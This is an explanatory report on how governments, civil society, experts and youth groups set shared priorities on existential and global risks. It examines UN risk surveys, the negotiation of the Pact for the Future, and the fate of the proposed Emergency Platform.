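# How governments, civil society and youth groups set shared priorities on existential risk

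## What a shared risk priority is and who takes part in setting it

A shared risk priority is an agreement among several parties that one danger should get attention or money before others. International bodies seek such agreements because no country can prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war alone, and because there isn't enough money and attention to prevent every danger. The parties include governments, non-governmental organisations, researchers and youth groups, and they begin with different priorities. Three large surveys in 2026 had different top risks. In January, respondents to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* most often chose geoeconomic confrontation, roughly the use of trade, finance and technology as weapons between states. In September, the United Nations ranked inaction on climate change first among its 28 risks. In October, the experts in Ipsos' *AXA Future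 Risks Report 2026*, a survey for the insurer AXA, chose artificial intelligence and big data, while the members of the public surveyed chose climate change.

Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in what people worry about, but a good part of it probably comes from differences in the questions asked. The Forum's result covered only 2026, AXA asked about emerging risks, and the UN's top risk was the one that scored highest for "importance", a term with a technical meaning in that survey. It therefore helps to define what is being ranked before asking whether the parties can agree.

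### Existential, catastrophic and global risks

The narrowest term in use is existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), defines it as a risk that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Bostrom divides these risks into four classes. Humanity might go extinct, or it might survive but stagnate permanently, for instance after a collapse from which it never recovers. It might also reach very advanced technology in a form that is badly and irreparably flawed, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects.

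Bostrom explains why existential risk needs its own term with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the lesser war could rebuild, and all the later history of civilisation depends on them. Someone who accepts this may rank a remote chance of extinction above a likely disaster that humanity would survive, while someone who gives most weight to people now alive may well not. Better data on the risks would not end this dispute, because it is about values.

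Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. It covers any disaster that would kill people or wreck lives on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Usage varies. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024) applies the term to climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on AI, counted as catastrophic anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars of damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Covid-19 passed both numerical thresholds without coming close to ending the species. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called recoverable disasters, such as a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years,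 "endurable", but added that this did not make them acceptable.

Official surveys use the widest term, global risk. The UN has no agreed definition, but for its first survey it adopted a working one that covers any event or state of affairs that would seriously harm "a large portion of humanity and the planet". The World Economic Forum defines it as something that would "negatively impact a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". Harm to GDP alone is enough, so a deep worldwide recession qualifies even if nobody dies.

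Every existential risk is a global risk, but humanity would survive most of what the official lists describe, and the surveys seldom ask about extinction directly. None of the 28 definitions in the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* (2024) mentions extinction. The entry on AI gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. Asteroid impacts, the textbook case of a natural extinction risk, share an entry with solar flares, which describes damage to satellites, power grids and other infrastructure. The UN's questionnaire also had people score severity from 1 to 7, where 7 meant an extremely severe impact. A respondent who imagines one pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and another that kills everybody has little choice but to give both a 7, or perhaps a 6 and a 7, so the difference that Parfit considered very large comes to one point at most.

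This is not obviously a mistake, since a list for 193 governments has to cover dangers they already face, and most respondents would have had to guess at the answer to a question about extinction. But a ranking of global risks is not a ranking of existential risks, even when the same risks appear on both.

### Four judgements that people confuse

Even if everyone accepts one definition, the question of which risk comes first combines four questions: how likely each risk is, how severe it would be, how soon it would strike, and which one to act on first. The UN rightly asks these separately in its questionnaire. The table shows one imaginary respondent's answers about four risks, with invented numbers on the UN's scales.

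| Risk | How likely by 2050 (1–7) | How severe (1–7) | How soon | Place in the queue for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 7 | 3 | Already occurring | 4 |
| New pandemic | 5 | 5 | In 8–15 years | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 3 | 6 | In 1–7 years | 2 |
| Asteroid impact | 1 | 7 | After 2050 | 3 |

The respondent's rankings differ but don't contradict each other. The respondent ranks disinformation as the most likely risk and the asteroid as the least likely, and the ranking by severity reverses that order. War comes after the pandemic in likelihood but before it in time, because the respondent thinks nuclear war fairly unlikely but expects that if it comes, it will come soon, out of present tensions. The ranking for action matches none of the other columns. The pandemic comes first because international bodies know how to organise vaccines and disease monitoring, and disinformation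 comes last because the respondent doubts that they can do much about it.

The United Nations calculates its "importance" score by multiplying likelihood by severity. For this respondent, the pandemic scores highest, at 25, though it ranks first in neither likelihood nor severity, and the asteroid scores 7. Multiplying is a sensible way to estimate expected harm when the severity scale is proportional, so that a 6 is twice as bad as a 3, but a scale that stops at 7 cannot represent extinction in proportion to lesser harms.

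Deciding which risk to act on first takes more information than the other three judgements, because it also requires knowing what would help, what it would cost and who could do it. The UN asked respondents to choose five risks for multilateral institutions to act on. A respondent could think rising inequality was the worst of the 28 risks and still leave it out of the five because national governments should deal with it. That would be a reasonable answer, and the United Nations reports that respondents in 2024 counted national action among the most effective responses to inequality.

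Coverage of the second UN report shows how a risk's imminence can be confused with its importance. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a story from the UN's own news service, put war first in its headline but reported further down that climate inaction was "rated most important overall". It also said that large-scale war had climbed 16 places "up the rankings", without saying which ranking it meant. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) makes clear that the rise was in imminence, as respondents had come to think of war as much nearer. War could not have climbed 16 places for importance, because it already stood tenth on that measure in 2024. Anyone who moved money from climate to war prevention because of the headline would have been relying on a ranking of how near the risks seemed, not how important they were.

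The same people can rank risks differently depending on the time horizon. In the World Economic Forum's survey, harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th of 33 risks over two years and fifth over ten. A ministry with a two-year budget and a foundation with a ten-year plan could therefore rely on the same survey and choose different priorities.

Severity can also refer to either the average outcome or the worst case, and two risks can match on one but differ on the other. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave dangerous AI capabilities and the competitive race among AI developers the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5. But they put the chance of catastrophe within five years, without new safeguards, at 21.5 per cent for the capabilities and 16.6 per cent for the race. The margins of error overlap, so the real gap may be smaller. Even so, someone concerned mainly with the worst case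 has some reason to rank the two risks differently.

### Who takes part and what each can do

A multilateral action involves several governments. In the UN questionnaire, this means three or more, and an action by two is bilateral. A multi-stakeholder action also involves companies, researchers and civil society, which covers non-governmental organisations and associations outside business. The UN's risk survey is an odd mixture of the two. Only 83 of the 1,111 people whose answers counted in 2024 spoke for member states, but respondents were choosing priorities for multilateral institutions, where governments hold the votes.

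Of the groups taking part, only governments can sign treaties, pass laws and raise taxes. Civil society groups can monitor whether governments keep their promises and press them when they don't. This pressure can be effective, but only on governments that care about embarrassment or votes.

Youth groups claim a stake in the long-term future because their members will live longest with the results. They also speak, imperfectly, for people not yet born, who cannot take part. The UN counted youth groups as part of civil society in its survey, so the results for its five groups of respondents include no separate ranking by youth organisations. It did ask respondents for their year of birth, but the menu ended at 2006, so the youngest possible respondent was about 18.

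Experts estimate how likely a risk is and how bad it might get, with more or less confidence depending on the evidence. Their training gives them less authority over whose losses should count for more. UN officials call the meetings, run the surveys and write the drafts. After the first risk report, the Secretary-General promised a task team on disinformation, standard procedures for global shocks and a second report by the end of 2026. These promises had to be modest because they concerned the UN system's own work. A treaty or a large new fund would have needed the member states' support.

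The people most exposed to a risk are often not the people who can reduce it. Experts in a study by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks of AI, but gave most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The Global Challenges Foundation makes a similar complaint about nuclear weapons, which could harm every country while nine armed states dominate the discussion. It concludes that civil society and non-nuclear states must have a place in policymaking. This follows if the aim is a list of priorities that the people exposed can accept as fair, but less clearly if the aim is action, because taking part in policymaking does not give a group a budget or an arsenal to negotiate with. Much of the disagreement about who should set priorities is about which of these aims matters more.

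### From a list to an agreement

A body that brings these participants together has four tasks: setting priorities, planning responses, communicating, and conducting diplomacy. The order matters because vagueness at one stage often causes problems at a later one.

Before a group can make pandemics a shared priority, it has to decide whose judgements count and how to combine them. When it then plans who will do what, by when and with whose money, its members may find that they agree on less than they thought. A member who wants vaccine stockpiles and a member who wants stricter rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses can both support "pandemics" as a priority, but they may agree on little else. The 2024 UN respondents seem to have expected such difficulties. Asked what stands in the way of managing risks, they named weak governance or coordination 1,568 times, lack of political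 consensus 1,388 times and wrong priorities 871 times. A better list of priorities would not, by itself, remove the obstacles they named most often.

Communicating means explaining the choice to the people who will pay for it and to those whose main concern ranked lower. A ranking can harm work on lower-ranked risks, because issues that draw less attention often lose funding too. The UN cautioned in 2026, as allAfrica reported, that environmental risks that had slipped down its list had become less visible but no less dangerous. Diplomacy means persuading governments to accept obligations they would not otherwise have taken on. It needs a negotiator who can trade concessions, and a mixed body has to decide in advance who may do that on its behalf.

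There are five competing views on who should set shared risk priorities. The most traditional is that governments should, because a priority changes little without a law or budget behind it. The UN's risk survey reflects the view that people from every stakeholder group should rate the risks, and that their pooled answers should inform the international agenda. Those who favour expert estimates argue that likelihood and severity are largely questions of fact, which require specialist knowledge and a careful method of questioning. Advocates of participation want civil society, youth groups and ordinary citizens to have a permanent role in the decisions, since they will live with the consequences. Supporters of a small board, such as the Existential Security Threats (EXIST) Board, argue that a group of former leaders and young leaders can combine political experience with a long-term stake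 and still be small enough to agree.

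## The case for leaving priorities to governments

The argument for letting governments set shared risk priorities is based on their power to reduce risks. To make laboratories that handle dangerous viruses safer, for example, someone has to write the safety rules, punish the laboratories that ignore them and pay the inspectors, and only governments can do all three. Scientists may be right that engineered viruses deserve more attention than floods, and a youth assembly may agree with them, but on this view their priority will not be carried out unless a government accepts it.

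Defenders of this view add that governments have to answer for their choices. If a minister moves money from flood defences to virus research, people whose homes flood will complain to the minister, not to the experts who recommended the move. This argument is weaker for the many UN member states that don't hold free elections. But those governments also control laboratories and armies, so leaving them out of a decision wouldn't make it easier to carry out.

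Developing countries have a further reason to prefer governments. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as that of the United States. A forum that mixed governments with companies and campaigners might have no such rule, and its better-funded members would probably come from rich countries. In the *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), the foreign ministers of China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, reaffirmed the equality of states and the principle of non-interference in their internal affairs. They described their group as representing two thirds of the world's nations and of humanity.

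Some support for this view comes from people outside government. When the United Nations asked respondents to its 2024 risk survey what would do most to reduce each risk, they named joint action by several governments 2,802 times and the next most popular answer 1,577 times. But the question was about who should act, and a respondent could want governments to act on priorities set by others.

Few defenders of this view want to exclude other groups. The best recent example of governments setting priorities together is the *Pact for the Future*, a declaration that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 2024. Its July draft combined "meaningful participation" by other groups with "the unique and central role of States". In practice, other groups may advise and lobby, but governments decide on the wording.

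### How governments negotiate a UN text

A negotiation begins with a mandate, usually a General Assembly resolution that calls for a text and roughly defines its scope. The Pact's mandate goes back to 2020, when governments marked the UN's 75th anniversary and asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on current and future challenges. He responded in September 2021 with the report *Our Common Agenda*. In 2022 the Assembly agreed to consider his proposals and set the terms for a Summit of the Future that would adopt the Pact.

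Ideas can be dropped before governments start negotiating. UNA-UK's *Civil society can push for action on Our Common Agenda* (2021) describes how an online consultation for Guterres's report gathered more than 520 proposals from over 1,750 participants in 147 countries. One of the most popular was for a senior UN official to champion civil society. More than 50 governments had endorsed the idea, but Guterres left it out. A risk left out of the mandate for talks faces a similar problem, because any delegation that doesn't want to discuss it can say it is out of scope.

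The President of the General Assembly then appoints co-facilitators, normally two ambassadors, to run the talks and write the drafts. Germany and Namibia did this for the Pact, according to the United Nations' *About the Pact*, while other pairs handled its two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations. Co-facilitators have more influence than their title suggests because they choose what goes into the first draft. Anyone who objects to a risk in that draft has to argue for taking it out, while supporters of a risk that was left out have to find a delegation willing to argue for adding it.

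Delegations go through the draft paragraph by paragraph, and the co-facilitators revise it. The Pact's first draft appeared in January 2024. By 13 September it was in its fourth revision, with 58 actions, and the adopted text has 56. A risk can lose priority when an action is cut, but changing a verb can do as much damage. A promise to "assess" a danger means much less than a promise to "address" it. A risk can also gain priority at this stage, most easily when a large group of countries jointly demands its inclusion and makes support for other passages conditional on it.

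Wording that delegations still dispute goes into square brackets. In the July draft, the co-facilitators bracketed an entire action on Security Council reform, with a note that it remained a priority. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) lists three actions on Security Council reform in the adopted Pact. Brackets keep a subject under negotiation, but they also make it something delegates can trade away.

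When agreement seems close, the co-facilitators start a silence procedure. They circulate the text with a deadline, and it counts as agreed if no delegation objects by then. Any objection "breaks silence" and reopens the talks. A government that strongly objects to one paragraph therefore has the most leverage near the end, when everyone else wants to finish. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) reports that delegations broke silence several times in the run-up to the summit.

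The last step is adoption, by consensus or by vote. Consensus means that no member formally objects when the chair puts the text forward. No country has a veto in the General Assembly. If one objects, any member can ask for a vote, and the text passes with a majority of those voting, or two thirds on important questions. Governments still prefer consensus, because the countries that would lose a vote are often the ones whose cooperation matters most. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed country took part, and none has joined the treaty since.

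### From the Emergency Platform to Action 54

In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing together governments, development banks, companies and scientists when a crisis spread across many countries and sectors. His example was the Covid-19 pandemic, when existing bodies dealt with health, trade and debt separately and vaccines went mostly to countries that could pay. In the 2021 version, the platform would be "triggered automatically" by any crisis of sufficient scale, whatever its cause.

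Governments liked the idea at first but asked who would decide that a crisis was large enough, who would belong to the platform and who would pay. Guterres answered in a UN policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). The Secretary-General would decide when to convene a platform, after consulting the President of the General Assembly, the countries and agencies concerned and, where appropriate, the President of the Security Council. He would consider how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether an existing body could handle it. The platform would last for a limited period, with staff on loan from UN agencies. Participants would promise money, technical help or a change of policy, and would be accountable for keeping those promises.

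He also suggested wording for the Pact, which makes it possible to compare what he asked for with what governments gave him.

| Version | What would start the response | What governments would give the Secretary-General |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Common Agenda*, September 2021 | An automatic trigger, in any crisis of sufficient scale | Nothing explicit |
| Policy brief, March 2023 | The Secretary-General's decision, after consultations | "A standing authority to automatically convene" a platform |
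| Action 54(a) of the Pact, September 2024 | No trigger | A request to "consider approaches" within "existing authorities" |

The word "automatically" was still used in 2023, but with a different meaning, since one official would start the platform after a round of consultations. By then Guterres wanted permission in advance, so that he wouldn't have to ask for it in the middle of a crisis. Governments refused him that too. The final wording, which the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* reproduces in full, drops the name "Emergency Platform" and requests that ways of strengthening the UN's response be considered "in consultation with Member States", without duplicating the work of existing emergency bodies.

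Even a more generous text would not have settled who could trigger an emergency platform or who would fund it. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024), published just before the summit, warned that any agreement would leave both questions open.

Governments had reasons to be cautious. Guterres had asked that the international financial institutions, such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, "cooperate with and report to" the Secretary-General on their part in a response. He acknowledged that they would remain fully accountable to their own boards, on which governments sit and vote, but a finance minister might reasonably have wondered whose instructions would prevail if the Secretary-General and a board disagreed. Still, the proposal was meant to make the response faster, and a Secretary-General who has to build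 support from scratch after a crisis begins will be slower than one who already has a mandate.

The proposal was weak from the start on the existential risks that powerful states create, and it became weaker during negotiations. The brief lists seven kinds of possible future shock, including pandemics, biological accidents or attacks, cyberattacks and events in outer space. The list doesn't name nuclear war or AI, although its last entry, for unforeseen risks, could cover almost anything. In the Pact they adopted, governments then stated that armed conflict is not in itself a complex global shock, but accepted that it could have effects across many sectors.

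### The last-minute amendment

On the morning of 22 September 2024, nobody was sure that the Pact would pass. According to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*, Guterres had three speeches ready, one for approval, one for rejection and one for an unclear result.

The uncertainty came from Russia, which proposed an amendment co-sponsored by Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to the United Nations (2024), the amendment would have added a call for non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and affirmed the primacy of talks between governments, reducing the role of civil society and business. Al Jazeera's *What’s the UN’s new ‘Pact for the Future’* reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, also complained of "despotism", saying that the co-facilitators, Germany and Namibia, had included mainly what Western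 countries dictated and had ignored Russia's requests for proper intergovernmental talks.

The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 countries, responded by moving that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and Mexico supported the motion. It passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. TASS, the Russian state news agency, lists the seven as Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria, Sudan and Iran. The President of the Assembly then declared the Pact adopted by consensus, and Russia distanced itself from that consensus without blocking it.

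The vote was on whether to consider the amendment at all, so the 143 countries did not necessarily disagree with its content. Many of them belong to the Group of 77, whose ministers regularly defend sovereignty and non-interference. They may have thought the Pact already protected both well enough, or may not have wanted to reopen a text after 18 months of work. Still, the vote counts against Vershinin's claim that the Pact was mainly a Western text, because African governments led its defence. The governments also set aside a proposal that would have given them a more exclusive role.

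### What consensus does to nuclear weapons and AI

Critics of this procedure say that consensus keeps only what no one opposes. If they are right, a UN text will be weakest on the dangers that great powers create, because those powers will oppose anything that constrains them.

The Pact's passage on nuclear weapons mostly bears this out. Under Action 25, governments promise to "advance the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", but they set no date for reaching it and no limit on the number of warheads in the meantime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 already required its members to pursue negotiations towards disarmament, so a nuclear-armed state that signed up to Action 25 took on little new. Including nuclear war on the list could satisfy someone who wanted only recognition of the danger, but it gives someone who wanted fewer weapons no more to hold governments to than before.

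The objection isn't quite right, though. TASS reported Vershinin as saying that Russia distanced itself from the Pact especially because of its provisions on disarmament, yet those provisions stayed in. A government with few allies can't always get a passage removed if the others are prepared to outvote it, but it can disregard the passage afterwards. Vershinin told the summit that the Pact was "simply a declaration, and a very vague one", and he correctly said that it created no new legal obligations.

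The Pact's wording on military AI became weaker over the summer of 2024. The July draft would have committed governments to "identify and address the risks" of military uses of AI. The adopted text commits them to continue assessing those risks, which any government that has commissioned a study can claim to be doing already. But the July draft was itself narrow. It presented the danger to peace and security as "misuse" of digital technologies, which covers a state or criminal group using AI to cause harm but not, on a natural reading, an AI system that causes unintended harm.

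Guterres was more positive. He told the summit that governments had reached the first "truly universal agreement" on the governance and risks of AI, as Mwangi and colleagues report. Calling it the first was something of an exaggeration, because the General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote that year, in March and July. The main provisions on civilian AI, in the Global Digital Compact, went further than those resolutions by providing for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can stop a company or an army from doing anything. Governments agreed fairly readily to create bodies to study and discuss AI but retreated from a promise to deal with its military side, which is roughly what the critics would predict.

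The great powers may not be to blame for all of this. The drafts alone don't show which delegation asked for which change, and co-facilitators may write a strong early version because they expect to lose part of it. The proposal that lost the most, the Emergency Platform, was not aimed at any great power. It would have given a UN official a power that governments preferred to keep, and small countries can be as protective of their authority as large ones. Consensus may therefore have a wider effect than its critics suggest, weakening both text about great-power risks and any text that would let someone act on a risk without asking governments again.

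### Building on a weak text

Supporters of the procedure reply that once every government has agreed in a text that a problem belongs on the UN's agenda, that question doesn't have to be argued again, and later decisions can add the detail. In the two years after the summit, this worked in one case and has not yet worked in another.

This approach worked for AI, where a few non-binding paragraphs in the Pact led to a UN panel and a global dialogue. In March 2025, at the first follow-up meeting on the Pact, Guterres urged the General Assembly to set up the panel swiftly, according to UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2025). The Assembly did so that August. Guterres (2026) told reporters in January that he would soon submit the names of 40 proposed members, and the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed later in the year.

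Action 54 has produced much less. UN officials completed two early steps on time, setting up an internal task team by the end of April 2025 and writing a short paper that mapped existing mechanisms and defined terms by the end of June. In July, the United Nations set December 2025 as the deadline for the standard procedures on global shocks that Guterres had promised. That was ambitious, since officials planned to consult governments only in the last three months of the year. The UN's progress page for Action 54(a) still listed no finished procedures in January 2026, and the UN doesn't appear to have published any since. Even if officials have finished them, the procedures would fall well short of the authority Guterres asked for in 2023.

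The difference between the two cases is probably due partly to the wording. In the Compact, governments named a body that they would create, so only its terms and members remained to be settled. In Action 54 they asked the Secretary-General to "consider approaches", and it is hard to say what would count as failing to do that. The panel was also easier to accept because it gives advice and takes authority from no one. If so, a weak text is easiest to build on when it includes a specific next step, and governments are most willing to include one when it requires them to give up little.

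A shortage of money has made the follow-up harder. Under UN80, the reform programme that Guterres launched in 2025, the UN is abolishing or downgrading posts and relocating staff. UN News' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that Guterres proposed a programme budget of 3.3 billion dollars for 2027, 1.2 per cent below the 2026 level, and that late payments by member states have left the organisation short of cash. A UN80 review found that 36 per cent of the mandates in the Secretariat's 2026 budget were duplicates, according to Ponzio and colleagues. This is an awkward time to propose new crisis arrangements, especially since governments warned against duplication in Action 54 itself. The cuts did not necessarily cause the delay, because the officials drafting the procedures needed time and political agreement at least as much as money.

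Guterres presents the reforms as a help to the Pact. At the United Nations' *We the Peoples* (2026), a July event with civil society, he said that UN80 had to strengthen the UN's ability to carry out existing commitments, including the Pact. Some of the changes could improve the response to crises. For example, the UN has agreed that its humanitarian coordination office and the offices of its senior country representatives should share premises as standard in 23 locations. But this is coordination within individual countries, and the Emergency Platform was meant for crises that no country office could manage. At the same event, a civil society speaker from Europe said that Secretariat staff tried to include outside groups but no longer had the capacity.

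Governments have not yet formally judged the Pact, and their reviews are due by September 2028. Until then, most scrutiny comes from outsiders. Ponzio and colleagues publish a yearly assessment, but for Action 54 they track only funding, where their results are mixed, so the assessment doesn't show whether the UN would respond faster to the next global shock. African leaders have also begun to press for results. allAfrica's *Africa Demands Action* (2026) reports that they met in New York in September 2026 to assess two years of the Pact and called for urgent action to turn its promises into measurable improvements for ordinary Africans. One of the meeting's chairs was the president of Namibia, whose ambassador had helped write the Pact.

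## The case for surveying every stakeholder group

Governments took 18 months to negotiate the *Pact for the Future*, and seven of them were still trying to change it on the last morning. A survey avoids this difficulty because respondents don't have to agree. Each rates the risks alone, an analyst combines the answers, and no delegation can block a result it dislikes. A survey also gives a say to people outside government. Civil society groups have no vote in the UN General Assembly, but they supplied more than a third of the usable answers to the UN's first survey of global risks.

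The main argument for surveying every stakeholder group is that these groups' perceptions determine which policies get support. The United Nations accepts that technical assessments are important, but argues that perceptions influence what anyone can do about a risk, locally or internationally. A health minister who believes scientists' warnings about engineered viruses will still struggle to fund laboratory inspectors if parliament, the civil service and the main charities all think the danger is remote.

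Surveys can also reveal agreement that negotiations hide. Delegates have reasons to exaggerate their objections, since they can drop them in exchange for something else, while an anonymous respondent gains nothing by exaggerating. If people in every region put the same risk near the top, diplomats know where to start. Repeating the survey shows whether the agreement lasts. The UN hopes regular surveys will serve as a "barometer" of how well international institutions are adapting.

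These are good arguments for finding out what people think, but weaker ones for acting on the resulting list, because people can be wrong about a risk and the list depends on who chose the questions and who answered them. The UN explained most of its choices, so readers can check them.

### How the United Nations built its list

The UN drew over 100 candidate risks from more than 40 well-known reports on global risks. The Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver then defined each one, reviewed the research on it, and estimated how likely it was to happen by 2050 and what damage it might do. A risk made the shortlist if it had a non-negligible chance of happening and would seriously harm both people and ecosystems.

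More than 20 technical staff from across the UN system reviewed the shortlist in consultations that ended in February 2024. Two committees of senior officials, the Deputies Committee and the Executive Committee of the Secretary-General, then endorsed a final list of 28 risks. Stakeholders could therefore rank only the risks that officials had already approved. Respondents could propose missing risks at the end of the questionnaire, but the UN's report doesn't list their proposals.

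The way officials divided up the risks may also have affected the results. Someone whose main fear is nuclear war could express it under "weapons of mass destruction", "large-scale war" or "geopolitical tensions". This overlap does little harm when people rate risks one at a time, because they can give all three a high score, but when they can choose only five risks, they could use three of their choices on the same fear.

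The National University of Singapore's Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk led the design of the UN survey's method and analysed the responses, according to the university's *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern* (2025). The questionnaire was open from February to May 2024 and took about 25 minutes. The UN invited people with professional experience of risk but told them they needed no specialised knowledge of any particular risk, so a disease specialist's opinion on debt crises counted as much as an economist's.

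Each risk's importance score is its likelihood rating multiplied by its severity rating, with a maximum of 49. Inaction on climate change ranked first with 37.2, followed by large-scale pollution with 36.0 and misinformation and disinformation with 35.4. Space-based events, which include asteroids, ranked last with 23.4. Most of the risks that people usually discuss as possible causes of extinction ranked in the middle. Large-scale war was 10th, new pandemics 12th, weapons of mass destruction 16th, and AI and other frontier technologies 17th.

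The scores in the UN's ranking are close together. Climate inaction, in first place, scored 37.2, and AI, in 17th, scored 31.0. A risk would get the first score by averaging 6.1 for both likelihood and severity, and the second by averaging just under 5.6, a difference of about half a point on each scale. The ranking has no margins of error, and several neighbouring risks in the middle may in effect be tied.

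Respondents also ranked their five priorities for multilateral action. The UN's analysts gave five points to each first choice, four to each second choice and so on down to one. The result of this scoring method can depend on which other risks are on the list.

The UN explained this scoring in an annex but doesn't appear to have published the totals. They are missing from both the *UN Global Risk Report 2024* and its online data explorer, where readers can look up each risk's importance and preparedness. Without the totals, readers can't tell whether respondents wanted institutions to begin with the risks they rated most important or with quite different ones, because no other question covered which risks should come first.

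### The filter that removed climate change

The UN drew up its own list, called Global Vulnerabilities, in place of the top-five results. These are risks that respondents considered important but thought multilateral institutions were poorly prepared for.

To measure preparedness, the UN gave each respondent five of the 28 risks at random. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how well institutions could identify each risk before it became a serious threat, reduce its likelihood, and limit the damage and help people recover. The UN then averaged the three ratings. Giving each person only five risks kept the questionnaire short, but at most about 200 people rated any one risk, so a difference of 0.1 between two preparedness scores could easily be due to chance.

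Eleven risks passed the filter. Disinformation stood out, and the UN sorted the other ten into three clusters. The environmental cluster contains pollution, natural hazards, biodiversity decline and shortages of natural resources. The societal cluster contains new pandemics, mass movement of people and "biorisks" (disease outbreaks of any origin that threaten people, animals or plants). The technological cluster contains cybersecurity breakdown, AI and the concentration of power through technology.

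Climate inaction, the most important risk, is absent because respondents rated institutions better prepared for it than for any other risk. Even so, the rating averaged only 4.8 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, and it was raised by a score of 5.5 for identifying the problem. Institutions scored 4.6 for reducing its likelihood and 4.4 for limiting the damage. Respondents seem to have thought that international bodies were good at measuring climate change but only slightly better than middling at acting on it.

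The wording of the questions makes the result even odder. The UN defined this risk as the "failure or reluctance" of governments and others to take substantial measures, but its preparedness questions were about how able institutions were. A respondent could reasonably think that institutions were able to act on climate change but weren't doing so. That opinion would raise the risk's importance score, because inaction would be likely, and also its preparedness score. The filter would then remove the risk because institutions were able to act, even though they weren't acting.

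The filter is still sensible because extra effort often achieves more on neglected problems, and a list based on importance alone would keep directing attention to subjects that already get plenty. But low preparedness doesn't guarantee that more effort would help, since institutions may be unprepared for a risk because nobody knows how to prevent it.

A bigger problem is that the UN gave no numerical cut-off. It shaded an area of a chart where importance was high and preparedness low, and some of its choices are hard to explain from the scores alone.

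| Risk | Importance (out of 49) | Preparedness (1–7) | Global Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 37.2 | 4.8 | No |
| Large-scale pollution | 36.0 | 4.6 | Yes |
| Mis- and disinformation | 35.4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 4.3 | No |
| Biorisks | 32.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 4.2 | No |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
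| Proliferation of non-state actors | 30.8 | 3.9 | No |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 | 4.1 | Yes |

Respondents rated non-state actors, which include terrorist and criminal groups, and power concentration equally important. They thought institutions were less prepared for non-state actors, but only power concentration made the list. War scored slightly higher than biorisks for importance and the same for preparedness, but only biorisks made the list. This may be because the UN drew each cluster from a single category of risk, and war is a political risk whose nearest neighbours on the chart are societal risks.

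A fixed rule would have given a somewhat different list. One simple rule is to multiply each risk's importance by the gap between its preparedness score and a perfect 7. Under that rule, nine of the UN's 11 vulnerabilities would still be in the top 11, but non-state actors and war would replace biorisks and pollution. Climate inaction would fall from first place to about 19th, so its removal doesn't depend on exactly where the UN drew the cutoff, but the omission of war does. The scores are so close that rounding could change some of the rankings, which is another reason not to treat the difference between the 11th and 12th risks as meaningful.

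### Who answered

The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. Most of the excluded responses were less than 53 per cent complete. The final sample included 436 risk experts and academics, 387 people from civil society organisations, 106 from business, 86 from the UN itself and 83 who answered for member states.

Every stakeholder group could take part in the survey, but eligibility was narrow. Civil society meant organisations, including youth groups, with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council, and business meant companies that the UN Global Compact recognises. People who already work with the UN are probably more favourable to multilateral action than others, and more familiar with the risks that UN bodies discuss.

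The geographical balance was poor. Europe and Northern America have about a seventh of the world's population but supplied 514 respondents, or 46.3 per cent. Central, southern, eastern and south-eastern Asia have more than half of the world's population but supplied 169. The UN described the distribution as "fair", and its account of its methods does not mention any weighting to correct the imbalance. Sub-Saharan Africa was better represented, with 219 respondents, but Oceania's regional ranking was based on 27 people's answers.

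Within these limits, the regions agreed on a good deal. All seven ranked climate inaction and natural hazards in their top ten. The differences were mostly plausible. A new pandemic ranked higher in sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere, and AI made the top ten only in eastern and south-eastern Asia and in the region that combines North Africa with western Asia. Supporters of surveys want results like these. A diplomat could learn from them that a proposal on AI might find more interest in Asia than in Latin America, though it would be unwise to rely on this because only 90 people responded in eastern and south-eastern Asia.

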